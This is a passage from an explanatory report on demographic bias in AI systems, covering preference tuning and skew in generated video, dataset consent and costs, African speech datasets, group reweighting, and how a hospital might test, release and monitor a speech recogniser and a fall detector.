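The 60–70% figure is an *R²*, which measures how well one set of numbers predicts another. It doesn't show that the data caused that share of the bias, or that balancing the images would remove it. If nurses are mostly women in this collection, they are probably mostly women in other web collections too, so a model trained on different images might show nearly the same correlation. Stable Diffusion learned from a different, larger collection, which the researchers expected to be similar. Nobody retrained a model on rebalanced images. The results for race were inconclusive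 because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

### From preferences to generated video

Preference data could also change who appears in generated video. Developers often tune video generators with reward models trained on people's choices between still images. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced bias through this whole process in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, using a set of tests called VideoBiasEval.

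The prompts described 42 everyday actions, such as "a person is baking cookies", and each video model made ten videos per prompt. Three AI models labelled the apparent gender and ethnicity of the main person. On 400 videos that people also checked, the labels correlated with human judgements at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity, so the ethnicity results are less reliable.

The researchers measured male skew as

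(videos of men − videos of women) / (videos of men + videos of women),

which is 0 for an even split and 0.5 when men appear three times as often as women. For this measure, the prompts named an ethnicity but no gender. When the prompts named neither, the researchers measured "White excess", the share of videos showing White people minus the share they would have if all groups appeared equally. They compared two base models with versions that other developers had tuned on preferences:

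| | Male skew | Published White excess | White share implied by the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 0.48 | 0.77 | 97% |
| InstructVideo (tuned from ModelScope) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 98% |
| VideoCrafter-2 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 89% |
| T2V-Turbo (tuned from VideoCrafter-2) | 0.83 | 0.64 | 89% |

Male skew was higher after tuning in both pairs, though the rise for ModelScope was small enough to be chance.

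The paper's published scores imply that White people appeared in 407 of ModelScope's 420 videos, or 97%, rather than the roughly 91% the paper reports. The paper gets 91% by adding an equal share of one-seventh (14%) to White people's 77% excess over an equal share. But the same calculation gives Black people, whose published score is −0.195, a share below zero. The scores make sense only if an equal share means one-fifth, because just five of the seven groups appeared in ModelScope's videos.

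The same correction removes an apparent benefit of tuning. The number of videos showing White people hardly changed between VideoCrafter-2 and T2V-Turbo, from 374 to 373. The published White excess fell from 0.69 to 0.64 because five groups appeared in VideoCrafter-2's videos and only four in T2V-Turbo's, which raised the equal share from 20% to 25%. The paper also reports no significant change in ethnic variety, measured by Simpson's index, in either pair.

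#### The original video data

The base models were heavily skewed toward men before any tuning, and Cai and colleagues checked whether the models' video training data, WebVid-10M, could explain this. Among 469,153 of its videos that showed one of the 42 actions and had a gender label, women slightly outnumbered men, giving a male skew of −0.11. The models' strong skew toward men therefore can't be a simple reproduction of the gender balance in this dataset.

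The researchers suspect that the gap comes from the image models that developers use to build video generators. They didn't test this, and the mix of people in web images would explain only part of the gap. In LAION-400M, men make up about 55% of the people whose gender is clear, while VideoCrafter-2 showed men in about 88% of its videos. Either the image data linked men with these particular actions or the models exaggerated a modest imbalance.

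For ethnicity, the video data and the models' output are both skewed toward white people. White people had an excess of 0.25 in WebVid-10M, or a share of about 39%. That skew could have contributed to their 89% and 97% shares in the models' output, but it is much too small to account for them unless it was amplified.

#### What people preferred

The next possible cause is the preference data. The researchers examined two public collections of human choices between images, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. For gender, they used only choices between an image of a man and an image of a woman, so each gender had the same number of chances to be chosen. People more often chose men for 18 of 26 actions in HPDv2, and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. If each action were a coin toss, splits at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time for HPDv2 and 48% for Pick-a-Pic, so neither is strong evidence of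 a general preference.

According to Cai and colleagues, both collections show a strong preference for White people, who account for 43% of the total in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. But these ethnicity figures are shares, with no similar adjustment stated for how often people saw each group. If 43% of the images shown were of White people, judges who chose at random would produce the same figure. A fair measure would divide the number of times people chose a group by the number of times they could have chosen it.

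The reward models give another reason to doubt a preference for White people. HPSv2.0 is a version of CLIP trained on HPDv2, and it didn't learn to prefer White faces from that dataset. On a set of generated test images, CLIP slightly favoured White people, but HPSv2.0 scored them lowest of the seven groups.

#### Changing only the reward

To test the effect of the reward model, the researchers took one generator, a faster version of VideoCrafter-2, and tuned it separately with three existing reward models. They also made two artificial sets of preference data. Both contained the same 2.94 million pairs of images, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. In one set the man's image always won, and in the other the woman's always won. The researchers trained a reward model on each set and tuned the generator with it:

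| Reward model | Preference for men, in standard deviations | Male skew after tuning | Share of videos showing men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | – | 0.80 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Men always win | 1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Women always win | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

The last two rows come closest to the experiment at the start of this section. They used the same generator, images and training procedure, and differed only in which images were picked as winners. Preference data can therefore cause a large change in who appears in generated video. However, no real group of judges is so one-sided, so the experiment does not show how large the effect was in any product.

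The existing reward models differ in more than their gender preference, and the table suggests that these other differences matter. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly but reduced male skew more than the reward model trained on data in which women always won. HPSv2.1 may also reward some other quality that is more common in the generator's videos of women.

Tuning with the reward model HPSv2.1 alone cut male skew from 0.80 to 0.23, yet T2V-Turbo had a higher skew than its base model even though its developers also used HPSv2.1. They combined it with two other reward models, which may have raised the skew. Comparing finished products before and after tuning can't show which component caused the change. To find out, a buyer would need the developer to retrain the generator with one reward model removed at a time.

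## Reducing the gap with new data and different training

Recording more people helps only if a shortage of examples is part of the problem, and it is usually the slowest and most expensive remedy. If a quality filter discarded slurred speech, the vendor can remove the filter and retrain on recordings it already has. If transcribers replaced dialect grammar with standard grammar, other people can retranscribe the recordings. A recogniser that cuts speakers off after a one-second pause needs a longer pause limit, and a camera that gets a weak pulse signal from dark skin may need radar alongside it.

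A detailed diagnosis can also change which data a developer looks for. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, found that three face verification models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her". They linked the difference to greater variation in hairstyle within that group. They suggest making the models less sensitive to changes of hairstyle instead of photographing more people from particular groups, some of whom already face too much scrutiny. The link is only statistical, so a developer would have to retrain a model to confirm the cause.

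### Recruitment, consent and cost

That finding came from Sony's FHIBE (Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark), which has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. The photographs are meant for testing, not training, but the consent process is a useful model for speech and video datasets.

Sony hired companies to recruit roughly equal numbers of people from 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that the resulting dataset has too many younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people, so recruitment targets can't replace a count of who took part.

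Participants signed a form explaining that their images would be public and that someone might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes. They can withdraw some or all of their data at any time and keep their pay. Sony aims to act on a request within 30 days by publishing a new version without the images and emailing users to ask them to delete the old one. It also tries to replace withdrawn images with similar ones. Withdrawal doesn't affect software that other people have already built with the data. This would matter more for a training set, because deleting a recording doesn't remove what a recogniser has learned from it.

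The safeguards also excluded some people. Recruiters had to turn away adults whose disability or illness could leave them unable to protect themselves from abuse, and everyone had to pass a short English test. Residents of four US states were ineligible, presumably because of privacy laws. One of the states was Illinois. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023) notes that companies there need consent to use biometric data even from public images. If the hospital copied these rules, it could exclude many patients with dementia or severe aphasia. It could include more of them by explaining the study in short sentences and pictures and allowing extra time for questions.

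Sony asked FHIBE participants about disability but publishes only totals. This protects their privacy, but outside testers can't use the dataset to compare errors for disabled and non-disabled people.

The median participant earned 12 times the local minimum wage. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and then discarded nearly two-thirds of them. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total was about $74 per published image, or $383 per person, excluding the work of 25 Sony staff. Speech data has different costs, but at the same price per person, collecting data from the 110 dysarthric speakers in the hospital's equivalence test would cost about $42,000.

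Meta's VC-1K, a set of 1,007 short clips for testing video-call software, is less well documented. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026, *VC-1K*) recruited people in five countries to film themselves on their own phones. Of the 899 clips that show a face, half show women and a quarter show people aged 51 or over. Black, White and Latino people each appear in about a quarter, but only three clips show East Asian people. These figures are for clips, and the paper doesn't give the number of people filmed.

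The participants in VC-1K gave informed consent, but the paper doesn't mention pay or how to withdraw. The dataset has no disability labels. The researchers compared video compression across lighting and movement but not across groups of people. Dark clips were among the hardest to compress, and there are only 24 of them, or about four for each of the six ethnic groups. A hospital could use VC-1K to test software for remote consultations, but 24 clips are too few to show whether dark rooms cause more trouble for patients with darker skin.

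### What new African speech data achieved

The best evidence that new recordings help comes from African languages, for which speech data was very scarce until recently. The African Next Voices project collected 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* puts the Gates Foundation's grant at $2.2 million. The grant works out to about $240 per hour of speech, although the project also had other funding.

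Google and African partners made another collection, WAXAL, by asking people to describe pictures in their own words. It has about 2,340 transcribed hours from 5,021 speakers of 19 languages, and nearly 12,000 untranscribed hours. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *WAXAL*, fine-tuned three recognisers on it and tested them on new speakers. Whisper-large-v3's average WER fell from 123% to 51%, and that of Google's Gemma 3n fell from 98% to 43%. (Invented text can push WER above 100%.)

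The reported word error rate for Meta's MMS fell from 51% to 42%, but the first figure covers 17 languages and the second adds two difficult ones that MMS didn't previously support. On the same 17 languages, the rate fell to about 40%, a larger improvement than the published comparison suggests.

Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026), in *WaxalNet*, give results for each language. The table compares the best existing model that covered all 19 languages with smaller models from the same family, each fine-tuned on one language:

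| Language | WER before | WER after | Language | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acholi | 60.7% | 33.1% | Malagasy | 21.8% | 11.7% |
| Akan | 47.2% | 29.2% | Masaaba | 66.3% | 45.0% |
| Amharic | 34.1% | 25.0% | Nyankole | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Dagaare | 54.8% | 28.9% | Oromo | 44.6% | 20.7% |
| Dagbani | 59.3% | 29.9% | Shona | 25.4% | 21.3% |
| Ewe | 49.5% | 29.1% | Sidama | 72.7% | 28.2% |
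| Fula | 52.7% | 38.7% | Soga | 64.1% | 42.8% |
| Ikposo | 84.3% | 69.2% | Tigrinya | 61.3% | 37.0% |
| Lingala | 35.3% | 30.1% | Wolaytta | 85.2% | 36.6% |
| Luganda | 31.9% | 11.2% | Average | 52.3% | 31.5% |

Recognition improved for all 19 languages, by between 4 and 49 points. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages shrank only from 63 to 58 points, because Ikposo remained very difficult to recognise. The ratio between them rose from 3.9 to 6.2, so a developer who judged the project by that ratio would conclude that it had failed, despite the improvement in every language.

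The researchers also left some languages out of training and found that data from the other languages was no substitute for fine-tuning on the missing ones. Similarly, the hospital should be wary of a vendor that offers plenty of speech from people with Parkinson's disease to fix errors on stroke patients' speech.

Adding more hours of training speech eventually brings less benefit. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) reports that one recogniser's WER for Akan fell from 46% to 30% with the first 50 hours, then hardly changed. Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025), in *Swivuriso*, describe a 3,000-hour collection in seven South African languages. When they raised the training data from 50 to 150 hours, WER fell from 40% to 26% for Xhosa and from 18% to 14% for Venda. Another 100 hours lowered it by only two points for Xhosa and not at all for Venda.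 Training on more data also took more steps, so part of the early improvement may have come from longer training.

### New collections with old gaps

New collections can leave out the same people as old ones. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3,000-hour Kenyan collection with quotas of at least 15% for each of five age bands, so at least 45% of speakers should have been 40 or over. Only 5.2% were recorded as over 40, and the ages of 39.5% are missing. Even if all of these speakers were over 40, the total would fall just short of the target. In Swivuriso, people aged 60 or over supplied about 0.4% of the clips, and none in three of the seven languages.

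The method of collection probably contributed. The Kenyan team's app didn't work reliably on older, cheaper phones, and many people were uneasy about giving their ID and phone numbers. In South Africa, applicants had to pass identity and face checks, which the team introduced to prevent fraud. Such checks can also deter real speakers who have reason to distrust the collector.

Paying by the approved hour can also disadvantage disabled speakers. The Kenyan project paid about $16 for each hour of speech that passed its checks. Speakers needed to read 800–1,000 sentences to produce an approved hour. An hour of raw recording held about 350, so earning $16 took more than two hours of recording. Excessive pauses or slow speech accounted for 9.4% of rejections. Someone with dysarthria would need longer to record each sentence and would risk not being paid for it.

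*NaijaS2ST* (2026) reports that speakers for a Nigerian translation dataset were instead paid $15 each for about 250 sentences. The hospital should pay patients for their time, including breaks, and reject a recording only for a technical fault. The South African team's limit of 20 minutes per session would also suit patients who tire easily.

### Who controls the recordings

Some people object to collecting more data even when it would make a speech recogniser more accurate. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained Whisper on 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language, taken from the web. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), staff of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, ask where OpenAI got the recordings and "who gave them the right to create a derived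 work from that data" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

Part of their objection is about consent, which is harder to settle for a language than for a photograph. One speaker can agree to the use of their own voice but can't agree on behalf of everyone who shares the language. Agnew and colleagues note that Māori critics also said Whisper transcribed te reo wrongly, which could damage the language. If people publish the faulty transcripts, learners may copy the mistakes and developers may train models on them.

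Collecting more speech data also raises concerns about payment and surveillance. Michael Running Wolf, who works on recognition of Native American languages, told Context, a news site, that companies have no legal obligation to pay communities for their data or give them access to it. A community could supply the recordings and later have to pay for the product built with them. Once software can transcribe a language, a government or employer can also search recordings of its speakers far more cheaply, and better accuracy makes this easier.

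One reply is that speech technology can help to preserve and revive a language, as Chandran also reports. Whisper is also free to download, so Māori developers can adapt it. Te Hiku Media's own work is a stronger reply, because it offers the same benefit without the loss of control. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that the broadcaster's recogniser is 92% accurate for te reo and 82% accurate for speech that mixes te reo and English. NVIDIA supplies software and chips for the project, so it has an interest in presenting it well. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) argues that community leadership also reduces bias and inaccurate data, since community members know the language best.

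Community control does not settle who acts for the community, so an agreement with one organisation may not satisfy everyone whose language it covers. Taiuru, a Māori writer on data and technology, argues that Māori themselves are among the worst offenders in commercialising the Māori language, and cites an online dictionary that charges its users.

Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC, negotiated more control in a project with Google. The team recorded about 600 hours of speech from more than 530 African Americans in 32 states. Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025) reports that participants received up to $599 for three weeks of answering questions, and that Howard owns the data. So far, only Google and historically Black colleges and universities can use it, and the colleges must apply for each project. The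 Dig, Howard's news site, reports that the researchers also met with the communities and sent participants newsletters.

These terms answer much of the objection about consent and ownership, but a critic could still say that the main commercial benefit goes to Google. JBHE's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition* reports that Google will use the recordings to improve its existing products. Black customers would benefit if those products then made fewer errors for them, and Google could demonstrate this by publishing its error rates from before and after it used the recordings. The restrictions also mean that a hospital whose vendor isn't Google gets no improvement from the data.

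African projects have tried other compromises. WAXAL's partners own the data they collected but agreed to release it openly. Marivate and colleagues chose an open licence for Swivuriso and added a statement against voice cloning. The statement may be hard to enforce, because the licence permits any use that credits the creators. Marivate and colleagues also describe two newer licences. NOODL sets different terms for users in developing countries than for users elsewhere, and Esethu reinvests licence fees in new data and local jobs.

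The hospital could apply the same ideas to patients with dysarthria. Its contract could let the vendor use the patients' recordings only to improve speech recognition, ban voice cloning, and require the vendor to give the hospital the improved version at no extra charge. Patients, or advocates they trust, should help write those terms.

### Giving a small group more weight

A developer can also change how much each group counts in training. If *p*ᵍ is a group's share of the training data and *L*ᵍ is its average loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), standard training minimises

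Σ *p*ᵍ*L*ᵍ.

Reweighting replaces each group's share of the training data with a weight that the developer chooses. Suppose a developer has 980 hours of typical speech and 20 hours of dysarthric speech. To give the two equal influence, it multiplies the loss on dysarthric speech by 49. Oversampling has a similar effect but includes each dysarthric recording 49 times.

Neither method adds new speakers. If the 20 hours came from ten people, a recogniser trained on their recordings 49 times as often may memorise those ten voices. A common compromise is to make each group's influence proportional to the square root of its hours. This lowers the ratio from 49:1 to 7:1 and gives dysarthric speech 12.5% of the influence, compared with 2% without correction and 50% with full balancing.

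A third method concentrates on whichever group is doing worst. It chooses the model's settings, *θ*, to achieve

min over *θ* of [ max over *g* of *L*ᵍ(*θ*) ].

Training starts with equal weights for all groups. After each step, it multiplies each group's weight by *e*^(*ηL*ᵍ), where *L*ᵍ is the group's loss and *η* controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With two groups whose losses are 0.2 and 0.8 and *η* = 1, the weights move from 50% each to about 35% and 65%. The worse-served group keeps gaining weight until its loss is no longer the highest. Researchers call this method group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

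Group DRO works badly when a group's high loss doesn't mean that the system serves it poorly. In speech, the loss on a recording often grows with its length, so a group that makes longer recordings can have the highest loss even if its word error rate is no higher. Bad transcripts and signals that are inherently harder to recognise can also raise a group's loss. Training then gives more weight to errors that it can't remove. The method also needs group labels during training, and it protects only the groups that the developer has listed.

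Removing information about a speaker's group from the recordings is rarely an alternative. Lin and colleagues explain that a developer can delete a sensitive word from a text, but accent and meaning are mixed together in sound. Trying to remove the accent often makes the speech harder to recognise.

The WAXAL experiments show why the weighting of groups matters. Olufemi and colleagues trained one model on all 19 languages, then trained it for four times as long. The average WER fell slightly, from 32.5% to 32.2%. But the languages that improved were mostly those with more data, such as Tigrinya (40.5% to 36.7%), while some with less data got worse, such as Acholi (33.1% to 35.0%) and Masaaba (44.3% to 46.6%). The researchers trained each version once, so chance may explain part of these changes.

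That experiment didn't test reweighting or group DRO, so a vendor that proposes either method for dysarthric speech should test it on new speakers and report every group's errors before and after applying it.

### Fine-tuning for one group

Fine-tuning a separate model for each group avoids some of this competition. On WAXAL, the 19 separate models had an average WER one point lower than the shared model trained for the same number of steps. The shared model was significantly worse for 11 languages and better for two. One point is a small loss in accuracy for having only one model to maintain, but the loss was larger for some languages than for others.

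A fine-tuned model can also get worse at things it used to do well. The WAXAL recordings are spontaneous speech. Olufemi and colleagues tested the same models on read speech, before and after fine-tuning:

| Language | WER on read speech before | WER on read speech after |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| Fula | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| Lingala | 16.5% | 23.4% |
| Luganda | 43.7% | 51.3% |
| Oromo | 64.9% | 71.2% |
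| Shona | 25.0% | 31.9% |

WER rose by five to eight points in every language except Amharic, though the Oromo figures are rough because the test had only 41 recordings. A recogniser fine-tuned only on dysarthric speech could likewise get worse for everyone else. The vendor could mix typical speech into the fine-tuning data or keep two models. With two models, someone has to choose the right one for each patient, and the hospital should test what happens when they choose the wrong one.

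### Synthetic voices and bodies

The simplest way to make synthetic data is to alter a real recording. *Group Relative Policy Optimisation Improves Multilingual Speech Recognition in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) pooled 7,412 hours of speech in 51 African languages to fine-tune Whisper. During training, it added background noise recorded in Uganda and varied the speed and bandwidth of the speech. The hospital's vendor could add ward noise in the same way, which would help if noisy rooms explain part of a gap. Slowing down a healthy person's speech imitates dysarthria much less accurately than added noise imitates a noisy ward, because dysarthria also blurs consonants and distorts vowels.

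A speech generator can also copy a dysarthric speaker's voice and produce sentences that the person never said. This adds words and sentences but no new speakers, and in earlier experiments the number of speakers mattered more than the number of hours of speech. The generator may also smooth out the irregularities that make the speech hard to recognise, because it learned mainly from clear voices. Its training data limits the range of voices too. For example, WAXAL's recordings for speech generation come from 103 people, with four to eight voices per language, all recorded in a studio.

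For the fall detector, a developer can render bodies of any age, size or skin tone, with or without a wheelchair, but still needs a source for their movements. If the developer records healthy 25-year-olds falling onto mats and gives them the appearance of 80-year-olds, the rendered people will still fall like healthy 25-year-olds. Care-home footage or advice from physiotherapists could make the movements more realistic.

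Synthetic data is therefore best for adding variety that the developer understands well, such as lighting, noise or skin tone. To check whether it helped, the vendor should train one version of the detector with the synthetic data and one without, then test both on real patients from every group. If the test used synthetic patients, the detector could score well by learning the quirks of the rendering software.

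### When a smaller gap is no improvement

All of these methods can reduce a gap by making the better-served group worse off. Suppose a vendor offers three new versions of a recogniser:

| | Better-served group's WER | Worse-served group's WER | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 30% | 24 points |
| Version A | 6% | 18% | 12 points |
| Version B | 18% | 30% | 12 points |
| Version C | 4% | 24% | 20 points |

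Versions A and B both halve the gap, but B doesn't reduce either group's error. Version C has a larger gap than B but is better for both groups. The change in the gap equals the change in the worse-served group's error minus the change in the better-served group's error, so a vendor should report the change for each group.

In the audiobook tests by Garnerin and colleagues, the gap in error rates between women and men narrowed by 0.7 points when women's share of the training books rose from 30% to 50%. The gap narrowed entirely because errors for men increased, although the difference may be due to chance.

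A small loss for the better-served group can still be worth accepting. If a new version raised most patients' WER from 5% to 5.5% and lowered dysarthric patients' from 40% to 20%, doctors checking a 200-word letter would correct one more word for most patients and 40 fewer for patients with dysarthria. The hospital should decide in advance how large a loss it would accept.

### Deciding whether to release the systems

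Even a retrained system may not be good enough for everyone. The hospital can release it for all patients, restrict its use, add a human fallback or withhold it entirely. Suppose the hospital applies its earlier pass marks, with 95% confidence that each group's WER is below 20% and no more than 5 points above the majority's. The recogniser produces these results:

| Patients | Measured WER | Upper limit for WER | Upper limit for gap | Decision |
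|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grew up with the language | 5% | 6% | – | Release |
| Learned it as adults | 8% | 10% | 4.4 points | Release |
| Aphasia | 13% | 22% | 17 points | Inconclusive, so doctors check every transcript against the recording |
| Dysarthria | 24% | 28% | 23 points | A person types the notes |

If the hospital uses a human typist for dysarthric patients instead of simply switching the recogniser off, these patients and their doctors still get the benefit of a transcript. The hospital can afford this when the group is small. For example, if 20 of its 1,000 weekly consultations (2%) are with dysarthric patients and a typist needs 45 minutes for each, the typist would work 15 hours a week.

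The diagnosis is a crude way to decide who gets a typist, because a recogniser may work well for someone with mild dysarthria. The doctor could check the first minute of the transcript with the patient and let the patient choose. A patient who prefers the recogniser should be able to use it if the doctor checks the result.

Human checking reduces harm but may not reduce inequality. Suppose unchecked letters contain 40 wrong doses per 1,000 letters for patients with aphasia and five per 1,000 for other patients. If doctors catch 90% of the errors in both groups, the rates fall to four and 0.5 per 1,000, so the risk is still eight times as high for patients with aphasia. The hospital therefore needs a limit on dangerous errors after checking as well as before.

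The fall detector needs a different decision because it can't refer a fall to a person if it doesn't detect it. If the detector passes for patients who walk unaided, but the hospital has too few falls among wheelchair users to judge it for them, nurses should keep making their usual rounds for wheelchair users. Nurses also need to know that the lack of an alert is weak evidence that those patients are safe. If nurses would cut back their rounds for everyone once the cameras were on, the hospital should not use the detector, because it could leave some patients less safe than before.

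### Monitoring people who stop using a system

After release, the hospital will have logs of the recogniser's use, but they can be misleading because people whom a system serves badly tend to give up on it. Suppose 1,000 consultations a month include 100 with patients who have aphasia. Half of those patients have mild aphasia and a WER of 8%, and half have severe aphasia and a WER of 18%. Doctors get tired of correcting the transcripts for severe aphasia and stop using the recogniser for those patients:

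| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations in the logs | 1,000 | 950 |
| WER for patients with aphasia in the logs | 13% | 8% |
| Share of aphasia consultations that used the recogniser | 100% | 50% |

Judging by the logs, the recogniser appears to have improved greatly for people with aphasia, although its accuracy hasn't changed for anyone. If the vendor then trains the next version on those logs, that version will learn even less about severe aphasia.

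People's natural speech can also be missing from the data even when they keep using a product. Howard University reports that Black users have learned to change their voices when they talk to speech recognisers, so recordings from those products contain little natural African American English. Low error rates on these recordings are partly due to users changing how they speak.

The hospital should therefore start from its appointment list, which includes the patients missing from the logs. For each group, it can calculate the share of consultations in which the doctor used the recogniser and kept the transcript. It should ask doctors and patients who stopped using the recogniser why they stopped. Each month, people could transcribe a random sample of recordings made with consent from every group, including consultations where the doctor normally types. Small groups need a larger share of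 that sample than their share of patients.

For the fall detector, the equivalent list is the hospital's record of falls. The detector's logs contain only the falls it detected, so nurses should record every fall they find, along with the patient's mobility aid and whether an alarm sounded.

The hospital should also keep its original test recordings out of the vendor's training data so that it can reuse them after each update. Before release, it should decide what would lead it to restrict the system again, such as the system failing the pass marks for a group, a serious injury after a missed fall, or a sharp drop in use by one group. The contract should let the hospital return to the previous version while the vendor investigates.
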